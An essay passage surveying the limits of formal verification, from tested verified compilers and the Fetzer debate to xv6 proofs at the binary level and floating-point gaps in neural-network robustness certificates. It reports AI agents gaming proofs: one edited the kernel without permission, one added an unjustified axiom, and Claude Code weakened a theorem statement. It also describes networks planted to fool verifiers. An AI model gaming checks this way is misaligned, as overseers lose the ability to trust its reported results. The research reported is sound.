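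Combining many instructions in one test also raises the percentage of tests that fail. If each instruction had an independent 9 per cent chance of triggering a defect, a sequence of 19 instructions would fail about 83 per cent of the time. Some of the failures were assembler errors, which a user would notice before running the program.

Another of Rinard's tests shows how little such a percentage can mean. It printed random source programs as text and read them back in with Axon's parser. All 13,770,000 programs failed because of a single layout mismatch. The source printer declared each variable on its own line, but the parser accepted only one declaration. After that repair and three others, 18,075,000 programs passed.

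### Where the faults were and where testers looked

The table below sorts the faults by location. It leaves out the inputs that crashed CompCert because Yang and colleagues do not report which part caused the crashes. For Axon, it covers only the assembly tests.

| Study | Proved code | Specification or machine model | Unproved connecting code | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
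| Fonseca and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rinard, Axon | 0 | 1, plus 1 shared with the printer | 3, plus 1 shared with the model | 0 |

All 31 faults are outside the proved code, but this is partly a matter of definition. When proved code fails because an assumption is false, testers list the fault under the assumption. For example, Verdi's stack overflow crashed code extracted from Coq, but the table still has a zero in its first column.

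The four zeros also differ in how informative they are. The one for CompCert is the most informative, because Csmith was aimed at optimisations and found many errors in those of other compilers. Fonseca and colleagues also searched the proved parts, but they excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers, so their results cannot show that those are reliable. The lean-zip test included proved functions but was aimed mainly at a kind of error that the type system already prevents. The zero for Axon is almost uninformative, because the test was designed to examine the model and the printer and bypassed the proved compiler passes.

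None of these studies tested a proof assistant's kernel either, so the soundness bug that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 could not have shown up in any of them.

I think the reasonable conclusion is narrower than the table suggests.

Proofs of compiler optimisations prevent a kind of error that is common in other compilers. The thin layer of code around a proof should be tested far more than it usually is, though the studies do not show what share of the remaining faults is in that layer.

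### What 4,600 clean sequences can establish

If one random sequence in 1,500 still triggered a defect in Axon's repaired model or printer, the chance of 4,600 clean sequences in a row would be (1 − 1/1500)⁴⁶⁰⁰, or slightly less than 5 per cent. The clean run is therefore good evidence that the remaining rate is below one in 1,500. But that rate applies only to sequences from the same generator, running on the same kind of processor. It does not limit how often a compiled program will fail, because a compiler may constantly use a combination of instructions that the generator rarely produces.

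Some faults are too rare to find by chance. Lean's memory calculation wrapped round only for the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ possible array sizes. A tester who picked 105 million sizes at random would have had about a one in seven billion chance of hitting one of them. Testers find such faults by choosing extreme values, as Rinard's script does, so they have to guess where a model is likely to be wrong.

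Faults can also hide other faults. The floating-point error in Axon's model surfaced only while Claude Code was checking its repair of the conditional instructions. Three of the four disagreements between the source printer and the parser showed up only once the parser could get past the variable declarations. In Verdi, the stack overflow appeared only after fixes for two other bugs affecting servers that had fallen behind.

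Axon may have passed the final test with a known error in its model. In May, Rinard noted that the model treats a fused multiply-add as a multiplication followed by an addition, rounding after each. The processor rounds only once, at the end. For example, suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and computes 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. The exact product is 1.21. Rounding it to 1.2 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.01. None of the five repairs in July concerned this instruction, so unless Claude Code had corrected the model in the meantime, 4,600 sequences did not reveal the error Rinard had described in print.

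More tests would help, but an instruction that combines two 64-bit registers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try. Showing that a model of the instruction is right for all of them requires a proof against a description of the processor's design.

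## Carrying the proof down to the hardware

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) finds no reason to think that a correctness proof would have prevented the false alarm. The program had not failed in terms of its designers' model, which did not account for the moon.

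Smith pictures a program, a model and the world side by side. Proofs connect the program to the model, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. Programmers write both the specification and the program in terms of the same model, so a proof that the two agree cannot test the model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations have the same weakness because they also run on a model. One of Smith's examples is a traffic light that detects vehicles by their metal and often misses bicycles. A proof that the light turns green for every vehicle it detects would not cover the bicycles it misses.

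The philosopher James Fetzer concluded in *Program verification* (1988) that verification as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" was not even theoretically possible. He argued that people can reason deductively about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a cause inside a physical machine, and people can learn what such a machine does only by observing it.

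Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1969 that one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) quoted this sentence without the words "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out the omission. Barwise answered that an environment could be either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer's objection applies if Hoare meant the physical surroundings, but the deduction is possible if he meant the model.

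### What the two sides ended up agreeing on

Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They argued that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that Fetzer had overlooked existing proofs about compilers, operating systems and processors. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such promises. He thought the proofs about compilers and processors did not help, because a real compiler or processor is also a physical thing.

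Other replies were calmer. Barwise reports one by Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith), who argued that at the level of single logic gates the difference between the physical object and its mathematical description is too small to matter. They wrote that denying such a description can be useful amounts to denying that physics is possible. Barwise also cites Dobson and Randell, who thought a proof was evidence that a program would run correctly, because it ruled out certain kinds of error. Barwise regarded verification as ordinary applied mathematics and thought models of computers were better than most, since people design computers and know how they work. He was more worried about models of a computer's users and surroundings.

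By 1990 little of the disagreement remained. In a newsgroup post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), Fetzer accepted that proofs give inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing against Fetzer there, found almost nothing in the post to disagree with. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later wrote in a column that egdaylight quotes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is close to Smith's phrase.

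Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Testing can also miss faults that appear only under rare conditions. Paulson's example is a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The overflow in Lean's runtime was a fault of this kind.

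I think Fetzer was right about the logic, but his argument is of little use to an engineer. It applies equally to the 8-bit adder, whose model is badly wrong, and to a processor that has matched its manual for years. An engineer needs to know how likely a model is to be wrong and whether more proof would help.

### A chip that its sellers called proved

The Viper microprocessor was an early attempt to extend proof to hardware. Britain's Ministry of Defence designed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, and promotional material advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. Cohn had written the proofs but objected to this claim in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989).

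The designers described Viper at several levels. The top level defines what each instruction does to memory and the visible registers. The second breaks each instruction into a sequence of events. The third, called the block model, adds units such as the arithmetic unit. Below that are the logic gates. Cohn had proved that the second level implements the first. But both levels represent the arithmetic unit by the same formula, which the proof never evaluates, so the proof would still hold if the unit subtracted when it should add. The proof for the block model was unfinished, and Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level.

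Cohn found errors in the top two descriptions, but none appeared in the finished chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Cohn also swapped the names of two wires while turning a diagram of the block model into logic, deduced plausible results from the faulty version, and noticed the mistake only during a later, unsystematic inspection. A proof about a lower layer is useful only if people build the device from that layer's description.

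### How much risk another layer removes

Suppose a proof about software assumes that a chip follows its instruction set. An engineer can replace this assumption by proving that the chip's circuit design implements the instruction set. Without that second proof, the assumption can fail if the design is wrong or if the chip differs from the design, so

P(chip breaks instruction set) ≤ P(design is wrong) + P(chip differs from design).

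The second proof removes the first term on the right, apart from the small chance that the checker accepted a bad proof, and leaves the second term unchanged. If the two terms were 0.01 and 0.001, the bound would fall from 0.011 to about 0.001. If the values were swapped, it would fall only to about 0.01.

Each new layer of proof therefore reduces risk and moves the assumption down a level. How much it helps depends on how often people make mistakes in the layer the proof now covers. Compilers and handwritten assembly are good candidates because testers and auditors have found errors in them. Verifying an established processor's arithmetic circuits probably helps less, because millions of users have already tested them.

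### Three systems with fewer assumed layers

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that keeps programs separate and lets them communicate. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. They listed their assumptions openly. The compiler, about 600 lines of assembly, the start-up code, the management of caches and the hardware all had to be right. Sewell, Myreen and Klein later removed the compiler from this list, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), by checking that the compiled ARM code matches the C code.

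The kernel still needs tests. Gerwin Klein gave Paulson a list of what to test, including code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations without a proof, speed, and use with other libraries. Klein's team also tests verified code to check that its interface is what they intended, because the proof cannot show that.

CakeML is a functional programming language with a verified compiler. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues built a small processor named Silver and proved that it implements its instruction set. They then combined this proof with the compiler's. The resulting theorem covers a compiled program running on a circuit written in Verilog, a language that chip designers use, but allows the program to stop early if it runs out of memory. The theorem does not cover the commercial tools that turn the Verilog into a configuration for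 a programmable chip.

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues chose a smaller but more realistic device, a light that people switch on and off over a network. *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021) describes a single Coq theorem about the application, its drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor. According to the theorem, every exchange between the processor and its devices fits a specification of the light's behaviour.

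| System | Top theorem | Lowest layer described | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel does only what its specification allows | ARM machine code | Start-up code, handwritten assembly, cache management, the ARM model, the chip |
| CakeML on Silver | The circuit produces the output that the source program allows, or stops early | A circuit in Verilog | The meaning given to Verilog, circuit tools, memory and input-output connections, the chip |
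| Networked light | All exchanges with devices fit the specification | A circuit in Kami, a hardware language inside Coq | Translation out of Kami, circuit tools, the network device, the chip |

In the last two systems, the instruction set is in the middle of the proof, like CompCert's intermediate languages, so a reader no longer has to trust its definition. If the definition described shifts wrongly, as the Coq definition of WebAssembly once did, the proof about the circuit would fail and someone would have to correct the definition. When a definition has a proof on both sides, a mistake in it cannot go unnoticed if it affects the final result.

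These systems are simple, though. Silver was a new processor with a new instruction set, and the light runs one small program without an operating system.

### The bytes of an operating system kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. It runs several programs at once on several processor cores and has a file system that is designed to survive power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved a theorem about the file of machine code that an ordinary build of xv6 produces. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly become 8,725 RISC-V instructions.

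Because the theorem is about the final binary, nobody has to trust the C compiler, the assembler, the linker or a definition of C. Such a proof could also have exposed the errors that Monniaux and Boulmé found in the unproved final part of CompCert, if those errors had affected the kernel.

The theorem assumes that memory contains the kernel's bytes each time the machine powers on, and that the disk contains the newly built disk image the first time. Every execution of the hardware model then preserves the kernel's invariants, which are facts that must hold at every step. Therefore, user programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, the file system stays consistent through power failures, and the kernel never uses a device in a way the model leaves undefined.

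Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved the shell and a few small programs correct, which gave them a theorem about what appears on the screen. If the user types `echo foo`, the system may print "foo" or an error message such as "exec echo failed", but it may not print "bar". If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell, the theorem allows any output from then on, even after a reboot, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

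A machine that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it produces output. They did not prove that every program keeps making progress, or that one program's data cannot leak to another.

This model has finite memory, unlike CompCert's, so a request for memory can fail. The proof tracks the free space on each kernel stack and reserves some of it for an interrupt, which can arrive between any two instructions while interrupts are on. The kernel's version of the `depth(10000000)` crash is therefore impossible in the model.

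### The hardware and device models

The model of each processor core comes from RISC-V International, the organisation that maintains the instruction set. The model splits each instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching the instruction's bytes or looking up an address. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of shared memory, two serial ports, a disk controller, an interrupt controller and power failures. Eight cores and the devices can take their steps in any order, and the power can fail between any two.

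The memory model is a numbered list of writes. Each core has a position in the list. When it reads an address, it may see the latest value as of that position or of any later one, so different cores can briefly disagree about what memory contains. Suppose `data` and `flag` are both 0 at first, and one core makes two writes:

```
write 1:  data = 42
write 2:  flag = 1
```

A second core, still at position 0, reads `flag` as of write 2 and gets 1. It then reads `data` as of position 0 and gets 0, even though the new value of `data` was written before `flag`. Placing a fence instruction between the two reads moves the core's position up to 2, so the second read must return 42. Programmers easily forget fences because tests may pass without them. The theorem would fail if xv6 lacked a fence that its invariants needed.

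The model assumes that a core's writes reach the other cores in order. The RISC-V standard also permits processors that reorder writes to different addresses. xv6 may well run correctly on such a processor, but the theorem does not cover that case. The model's start address comes from a virtual board in the emulator QEMU, so anyone applying the theorem to a physical board would have to compare the board's memory layout, devices and ordering rules with the model.

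When the power comes on in the model, the registers contain arbitrary values, except where the standard or the platform fixes them, but memory always contains exactly the kernel's bytes. On a real computer, some other program or circuit has to load those bytes, and the theorem assumes that it does so correctly.

### Boot code, page tables and devices

With eight cores and several devices, events can happen in an enormous number of orders. Kaashoek and Zeldovich handle this with separation logic, in which a proof about a piece of code may use only the registers and memory that code owns. For example, a counter that several cores share belongs to a lock. A core that takes the lock receives ownership of the counter, adds 1, and has to give ownership back when it releases the lock. While the core holds the lock, the proof can treat it as if it were alone.

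A processor never finishes running, so it has no final result to reason about. The proof of a function instead shows that the machine can safely keep running, provided it can safely continue from the point the function returns to. The proof of the calling code must establish that condition. A general theorem then converts these proofs into a statement about the hardware model that does not mention ownership. Applying the theorem also protects against the kind of contradiction found in the SLTI theorem for SP1, because the developers must show that the machine's actual starting state satisfies every invariant.

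At start-up, the cores use physical memory addresses directly. They later switch to a page table, which translates the addresses in a program into physical ones. One core may switch before another, so an address that works on the first may not work on the second. The proof therefore records how far each core has got and which addresses that core can use.

The kernel also switches page tables whenever it starts or resumes a user program. Each core keeps recent address translations in a small store called the TLB. The switching code empties the TLB, selects the new table, and empties the TLB again. In between, the TLB may hold entries from either table. This is safe only because both tables map the running code's page to the same place, which the proof has to establish. seL4's developers had assumed that the TLB was managed correctly.

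Device access requires a similar argument. The disk controller reads and writes memory by itself while the cores are running. When the kernel submits a request, it gives the controller ownership of the relevant memory until the request is complete. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to prove that both the driver and the model of the controller follow this arrangement. The theorem would still be true if a real controller wrote to memory after reporting that it had finished, even though that write could overwrite anything.

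### Recovery after a power failure

Deleting a file changes several blocks on the disk, and a power failure halfway through could leave them inconsistent. xv6 first copies the changed blocks into a log, then writes a header that lists them, and only then updates the blocks in their normal places. After a failure, the kernel reads the header and repeats any updates it lists. The change therefore takes effect when the header reaches the disk.

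But the header is in a two-sector block, and the disk model assumes only that each sector is written whole. A failure could leave one sector new and the other old. The proof shows that this does no harm, because the header fits into the first 124 bytes of the block and recovery reads only those bytes of it. The disk therefore contains either the complete old header or the complete new one.

A disk may also report that a write is finished when the data is still in a cache that loses its contents without power. In the model, the controller caches writes this way only if the driver accepts a certain feature during start-up. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved from the driver's code that xv6 does not accept it, so a write reported as finished is on the disk.

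A real disk could break either rule. But the proof has replaced a vague assumption that the file system survives power failures with two specific claims about disks, which a manufacturer can confirm and a tester can try to refute by cutting the power. I think much of the value of proving lower layers is that the assumptions that remain tend to become easier to check.

### What the AI agents did

The Coq development has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. Claude Code helped write the proofs and the specifications of internal functions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall method and were heavily involved in the main abstractions. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The work took 102 days, including building the framework.

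A proof about exact bytes breaks easily. Changing one line of C can move much of the kernel to new addresses, and many of the proofs then need repair. Kaashoek and Zeldovich consider it impractical to repair them by hand each time, but the agents did so with little help.

The agents also tried to avoid a difficult proof. The function `ialloc` reserves a record for a new file, releases its lock on the block that contains the record, and then looks the record up again. An agent could not prove that no other core would interfere in between. On one attempt, it changed the kernel so that `ialloc` did not release the block, which the researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to change the official source code. On another, it added an axiom, `create_fresh_ty`, which an automatic report of the theorem's axioms exposed. The property was unprovable because of a bug in another function,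 `iput`. Once the researchers fixed that bug, the proof was possible, though still difficult.

Checking which axioms a proof depends on would not have caught the theorem statement that Claude Code weakened in CertiCoq's ANF proof. It also would not catch a mistake in the hardware model that makes the proof easier.

The project found 11 bugs in xv6. One could crash the kernel by letting it follow the parent link of a directory that another program had already deleted, or create files inside that directory. The researchers found this bug when a proof got stuck on a function that needed a check that was missing. They also found one bug in the official RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean. The proof assumes that the RISC-V model is correct, so an undiscovered error in the model could still make the theorem misleading. Connecting the proof to a verified processor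 would make the model an intermediate layer between the software and the hardware, as in the networked light.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem have used AI to write proofs about many programs instead of many layers. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

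The size limit may matter less than it seems, since the file that overflowed Lean's runtime was only 156 bytes long. The restriction to one thread excludes the interference between cores that took up much of the xv6 proof. A library with this guarantee could also return wrong answers without causing a memory error.

### Processors that leak, forget and miscalculate

Modern processors use speculative execution, which means they guess what a program will do next, work ahead, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. The registers and memory end up as the instruction set requires, but the discarded work can affect how long later operations take, and those timing differences can reveal secrets. In *Meltdown* (2018), Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues read the kernel's memory from an ordinary program at up to 503 kilobytes per second. Manufacturers and operating system developers have since closed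 that leak.

This kind of leak doesn't contradict the theorems about seL4's or xv6's results, because the processor still computes every result correctly. The xv6 theorem shows that programs can't corrupt the kernel's memory, but not that they can't learn what it contains. A proof that ruled out such leaks would need a model of timing and speculative execution, whose details vary between chips with the same instruction set.

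Memory can also break a much more basic assumption, that a stored value stays the same until something writes to it. Kim, Daly and colleagues found in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that some patterns of ordinary reads could change bits in neighbouring memory cells in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. In the xv6 proof, a core that owns a memory location can rely on its value, and the kernel's instructions never change, but a single flipped bit can violate either condition.

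GPUs, the processors that run most neural networks, have the same weakness. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, in *GPUHammer* (2025), produced eight bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000. In their tests, one flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Any theorem about that classifier would have applied to the weights as they were before the bit flipped.

Some processors calculate wrongly. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a processor core at Facebook that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, with no error message. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports that Google finds a few such cores per several thousand machines. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to silent data corruption, a count that excludes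 any corruption nobody noticed.

Proving the circuit design correct would not have caught the defect in the Facebook core, because the defect was in one copy of the chip and other copies gave the right answer. In the inequality above, such defects belong to the term for a chip that differs from its design, which no proof about the design can reduce. This term may be small for one laptop, but if one machine in a thousand has a faulty core, a job that uses 10,000 machines will run on about ten faulty ones.

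Engineers can reduce that risk by running the same calculation on two chips and comparing the answers. Viper's designers planned for this, and made the chip stop when it detected an error so that several could run side by side. Two chips with unrelated defects will rarely give the same wrong answer. But if the design itself is wrong, both chips will make the same mistake and comparing their answers won't reveal it. A proof about the design is most useful against these shared errors.

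## Neural networks verified in exact arithmetic and run in floating point

A neural network computes its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most proofs about networks treat the numbers as real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Processors usually store them in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, and round after nearly every operation. The processor therefore computes a different function from the one in the theorem, even if the chip has no defect and no memory bit flips.

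### What a robustness certificate guarantees

An image classifier turns a picture's pixel values into one score per class and answers with the class that has the highest score. For many classifiers, a change too small for a person to see can change the answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A robustness certificate for an input x and a radius ε guarantees that there are none nearby:

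class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is usually the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture has 784 pixels, a radius of 0.3 allows someone to change one pixel by 0.3 or all of them by about 0.01.

The certificate doesn't mean that the answer is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is confidently wrong about x may stay wrong throughout the region.

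Some verifiers, the programs that issue certificates, analyze every neuron to cover the whole region, which can be very slow. A faster method uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Suppose the score for "cat" is 5.0 and the score for "dog", the runner-up, is 3.8, so the margin is 1.2. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.3 can lower the margin by at most 0.9, so "cat" still wins. Moving it by 0.5 could lower the margin by 1.5, so the method issues no certificate, even though there may be no adversarial example.

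To find L, a certifier computes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplies these factors together. For a layer's weight matrix, this factor is called the spectral norm. The certifier computes L once per network, and each certificate then takes one run of the network and a few comparisons.

### One sum, two answers

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the trouble with a sum of three numbers: 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. The real answer is 1. The common 64-bit floating-point format has room for 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even numbers, and 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. The order of the additions therefore matters:

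(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Each neuron in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and in floating point, rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. On hardware that adds many numbers in parallel, it can also change from one run to the next. The same file of weights can therefore define many slightly different functions, and a proof in real arithmetic may not describe any of them exactly.

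Axon's model of the ARM processor also described floating point incorrectly, but someone could correct that model without changing the theorem's wording. Here the mismatch is in the theorem itself, which is about real numbers, while the network runs in floating point.

### Early attacks near the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this mismatch to attack MIPVerify, a verifier meant to decide every case exactly. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it. They then found the point in the certified region where the network's margin was smallest, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding error changed the network's classification. This produced an adversarial example in a region that MIPVerify had certified as free of them.

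They attacked five implementations of the same kind of layer, all available through the PyTorch library. Rounding errors differed between implementations, so they had to search for adversarial examples separately for each one.

The certifier's own arithmetic can also introduce rounding errors. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited these errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, even for linear models, where a simple formula gives the exact radius. They proposed rounding every step in the certifier's calculation in the safe direction. This protects against rounding errors in the certifier, but not against a network that runs in different arithmetic from the one the certifier assumes.

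### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true. Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. What a theoretically sound verifier certifies is true of the network in real arithmetic, while what a practically sound one certifies is true of every output the deployed network can produce, given the number format, the rounding rule and all the orders of addition its environment allows.

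Many verifiers get theoretical soundness from interval arithmetic. They replace each number with a lower and an upper bound, and round the lower bound down and the upper bound up after every step. Szász and colleagues prove that the final interval always contains the exact-arithmetic answer. The interval also contains the floating-point answer if the deployed network adds in the same order as the verifier.

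Interval arithmetic can miss the device's answer if the verifier and the device add numbers in different orders. Suppose the verifier adds 1 + 1 first and then 2⁵³. Every step is exact, so the interval is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A device that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding. It returns 2⁵³, which is outside the interval even though the interval arithmetic was correct.

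A verifier could account for differences in summation order by using the order that gives the lowest result for its lower bound and the order that gives the highest for its upper bound, but no simple rule finds these orders. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the lowest result, even though small numbers then tend to be lost to rounding. For example, with 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, starting with the largest gives 2⁵³ + 6, because the total rounds up to the next even number each time 1.25 is added, while starting with the smallest gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is computationally intractable in general.

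More sophisticated verifiers track formulas instead of plain intervals. This brings no advantage for a simple sum, so they have the same weakness. One family also widens its intervals to allow for rounding, but a long enough sum can exceed the allowance.

### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász and colleagues then built networks to exploit the weakness. They started with an ordinary classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added a hidden component that reacts to the precision or the order of the arithmetic. The altered network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent of the same images correctly in others.

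The order-sensitive networks ran in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. With PyTorch on a GPU, the first of these networks was wrong on almost every image when it received one at a time and worked normally when it received ten at a time.

They also ran eight well-known verifiers on the networks, in ten configurations. Since each network could give wrong answers in some possible environment, a practically sound verifier should have certified none of the 100 test images.

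| Network's trigger | Environments where it misbehaved | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One of the two precisions tested | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because that network never misbehaved in any environment Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, since it is very hard to list all the orders a complex system might use. The second and third order-sensitive networks show that a verifier that catches one such network may miss another. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder of the two to luck, because their propositions rule out any general guarantee for these methods.

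These networks show that rounding can undermine a certificate when someone plants a fault, but not how often it does so in networks that nobody has tampered with.

### A verified certifier that issued false certificates

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) had removed most other sources of error from Lipschitz-based certification. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes three faults in an earlier, unverified certifier. The first made it underestimate L for layers with small weights. They used this fault to obtain certificates at radius 1.58 for almost all of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of them. The second made it certify any output whose scores were all equal, even though the slightest change to such an output can alter the answer. The third was that rounding could make it calculate L as 0 and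 certify everything.

The earlier certifier's method for finding spectral norms was also unsuitable, because it approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues used a method that approaches the true value from above. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, the language used for IronFleet, and had it calculate with exact fractions. Taking a few standard mathematical facts as axioms, they proved that the certifier issues a certificate only if the network is robust.

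However, their specification described the network in real arithmetic. They acknowledged the gap between this and floating point, and left it for future work. There was some reason to hope the gap was harmless. Multiplying the worst cases of all the layers usually makes L much larger than necessary, so certificates tend to have slack, which might be enough to absorb the rounding errors.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the three networks that the certifier's developers had used. The networks classify MNIST digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and run in 32-bit floating point. Murray looked for pairs of inputs within the certified radius of each other that the running network classified differently.

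Murray found such pairs for all three networks and stopped after collecting 30 for each. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The smallest possible difference between two ordinary digital images, one brightness level in one pixel, is about 0.004, or about 2,000 times the largest radius. In 16-bit floating point, the radii were much larger and reached about 0.009.

The next search was closer to how someone would use a certifier. It started from real test images, looked only at ordinary digital images within the standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), and found no false certificates. It could have missed some, but the result makes sense because a false certificate requires rounding errors larger than the slack, and in these networks the errors were tiny while most certificates had plenty of slack.

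Murray then altered the networks so that very large intermediate values almost cancel in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating point. This increased the difference between real and floating-point outputs by a factor of about a million. L did not change, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST images. For 24 of those, the search found an ordinary image within the standard radius that the running network classified differently. It did the same for 204 certified images in Fashion MNIST and 370 in CIFAR-10, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those certified. The search was not exhaustive, so the true counts may be higher.

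The altered MNIST network was 98.33 per cent accurate, down from 98.40 per cent, so an accuracy test would hardly have raised suspicion.

### Adding a bound on the rounding

Using a larger L would not solve the problem. A network in floating point has no Lipschitz constant at all, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps L for the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds how far the floating-point margin can be from the real one. Let E₁ be this bound at the input x, and E₂ a bound that holds everywhere within ε of x. If the running network reports a margin of m at x, then:

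- The real margin at x is at least m − E₁.
- The real margin at any x′ within ε is at least m − E₁ − Lε.
- The floating-point margin at x′ is at least m − E₁ − Lε − E₂.

The certifier issues a certificate if the last quantity is positive for every competing class. In the cat example, m is 1.2 and Lε is 0.9. If E₁ and E₂ are 0.01 and 0.02, then 0.27 is left and the certifier issues the certificate. If E₁ and E₂ add up to more than 0.3, it does not.

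The two bounds come from a standard result about sums of products. In 32-bit floating point, a sum of n products has an error of at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the total of the products' absolute values. For 784 products, that is about 0.005 per cent of the total. Murray applies this result layer by layer, since each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds some of its own. The proof must also show that no number grows too large for the format, because the error formula doesn't hold if one does.

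The standard result holds for every order of addition. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, it allows an error of about 6, and the actual error is 1. Large numbers that cancel still count at full size, so they make E₁ and E₂ large, which is why the altered networks can't be wrongly certified. The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found and certified nothing at the standard radii for the altered networks.

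It also certifies fewer inputs for honest networks. Murray recovers some of the lost certifications by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, measuring how far the 32-bit version is from it, and using those measurements in place of part of the worst-case calculation. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified under each method.

| Task and radius | Real arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding bound | Bound with measurements |
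|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data), 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 kinds of characters), 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 kinds of characters), 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

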